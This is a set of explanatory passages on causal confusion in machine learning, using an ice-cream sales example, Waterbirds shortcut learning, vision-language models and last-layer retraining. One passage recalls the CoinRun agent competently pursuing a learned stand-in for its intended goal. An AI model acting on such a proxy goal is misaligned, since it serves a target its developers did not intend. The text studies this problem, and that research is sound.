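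So far this is a limit on capability, since the model predicts badly in a new place. The alignment problem appears when someone uses the model to act. If an ice-cream seller asks it how to raise sales, it might suggest handing out shorts, which won't help on a cloudy day. A model that only predicts can use shorts as a sign of sunshine without much harm, but one that makes decisions must account for the fact that shorts don't increase sales. Its actions will also keep producing situations that were absent from the training data. If the model has learned a stand-in for its intended goal, it may pursue that stand-in very competently, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran to the wall.

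The researchers thought causal confusion might not prevent models from becoming highly competent, but was more likely to prevent them from reasoning with the concepts that people use. Results since then are consistent with this view, at least on competence. The newest models answer nearly all of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, which would be surprising if causal confusion severely limited competence.

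The argument depends on a hidden cause, but in most bird pictures the bird is visible and determines the label, so a network could in principle reach zero error without using the background. Waterbirds therefore shows that networks take shortcuts even when the argument does not apply. In large collections of text, the surrounding words may also reveal much of what the shorts example hides, such as the place and the season.

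Another objection is that large models are trained on a great deal of text about causes, and might learn from it as people learn most of their science from books rather than their own experiments. But a model could describe causes correctly when asked and still rely on correlations when it acts. Vision-language models offer a rough parallel. Their encoders represent the number of legs shown in a picture, but the models still answer with the number that animal usually has.

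The researchers say they are least certain whether a small amount of further training can correct what a model learned from its first, much larger dataset. The image experiments are somewhat encouraging, since retraining the last layer of a Waterbirds classifier on about 500 balanced pictures was enough to repair it. But the people who balanced those pictures already knew that the background was the shortcut. The ice-cream model would similarly need examples in which shorts and sunshine are unrelated, and only someone who already suspected that the weather mattered would know to collect them.
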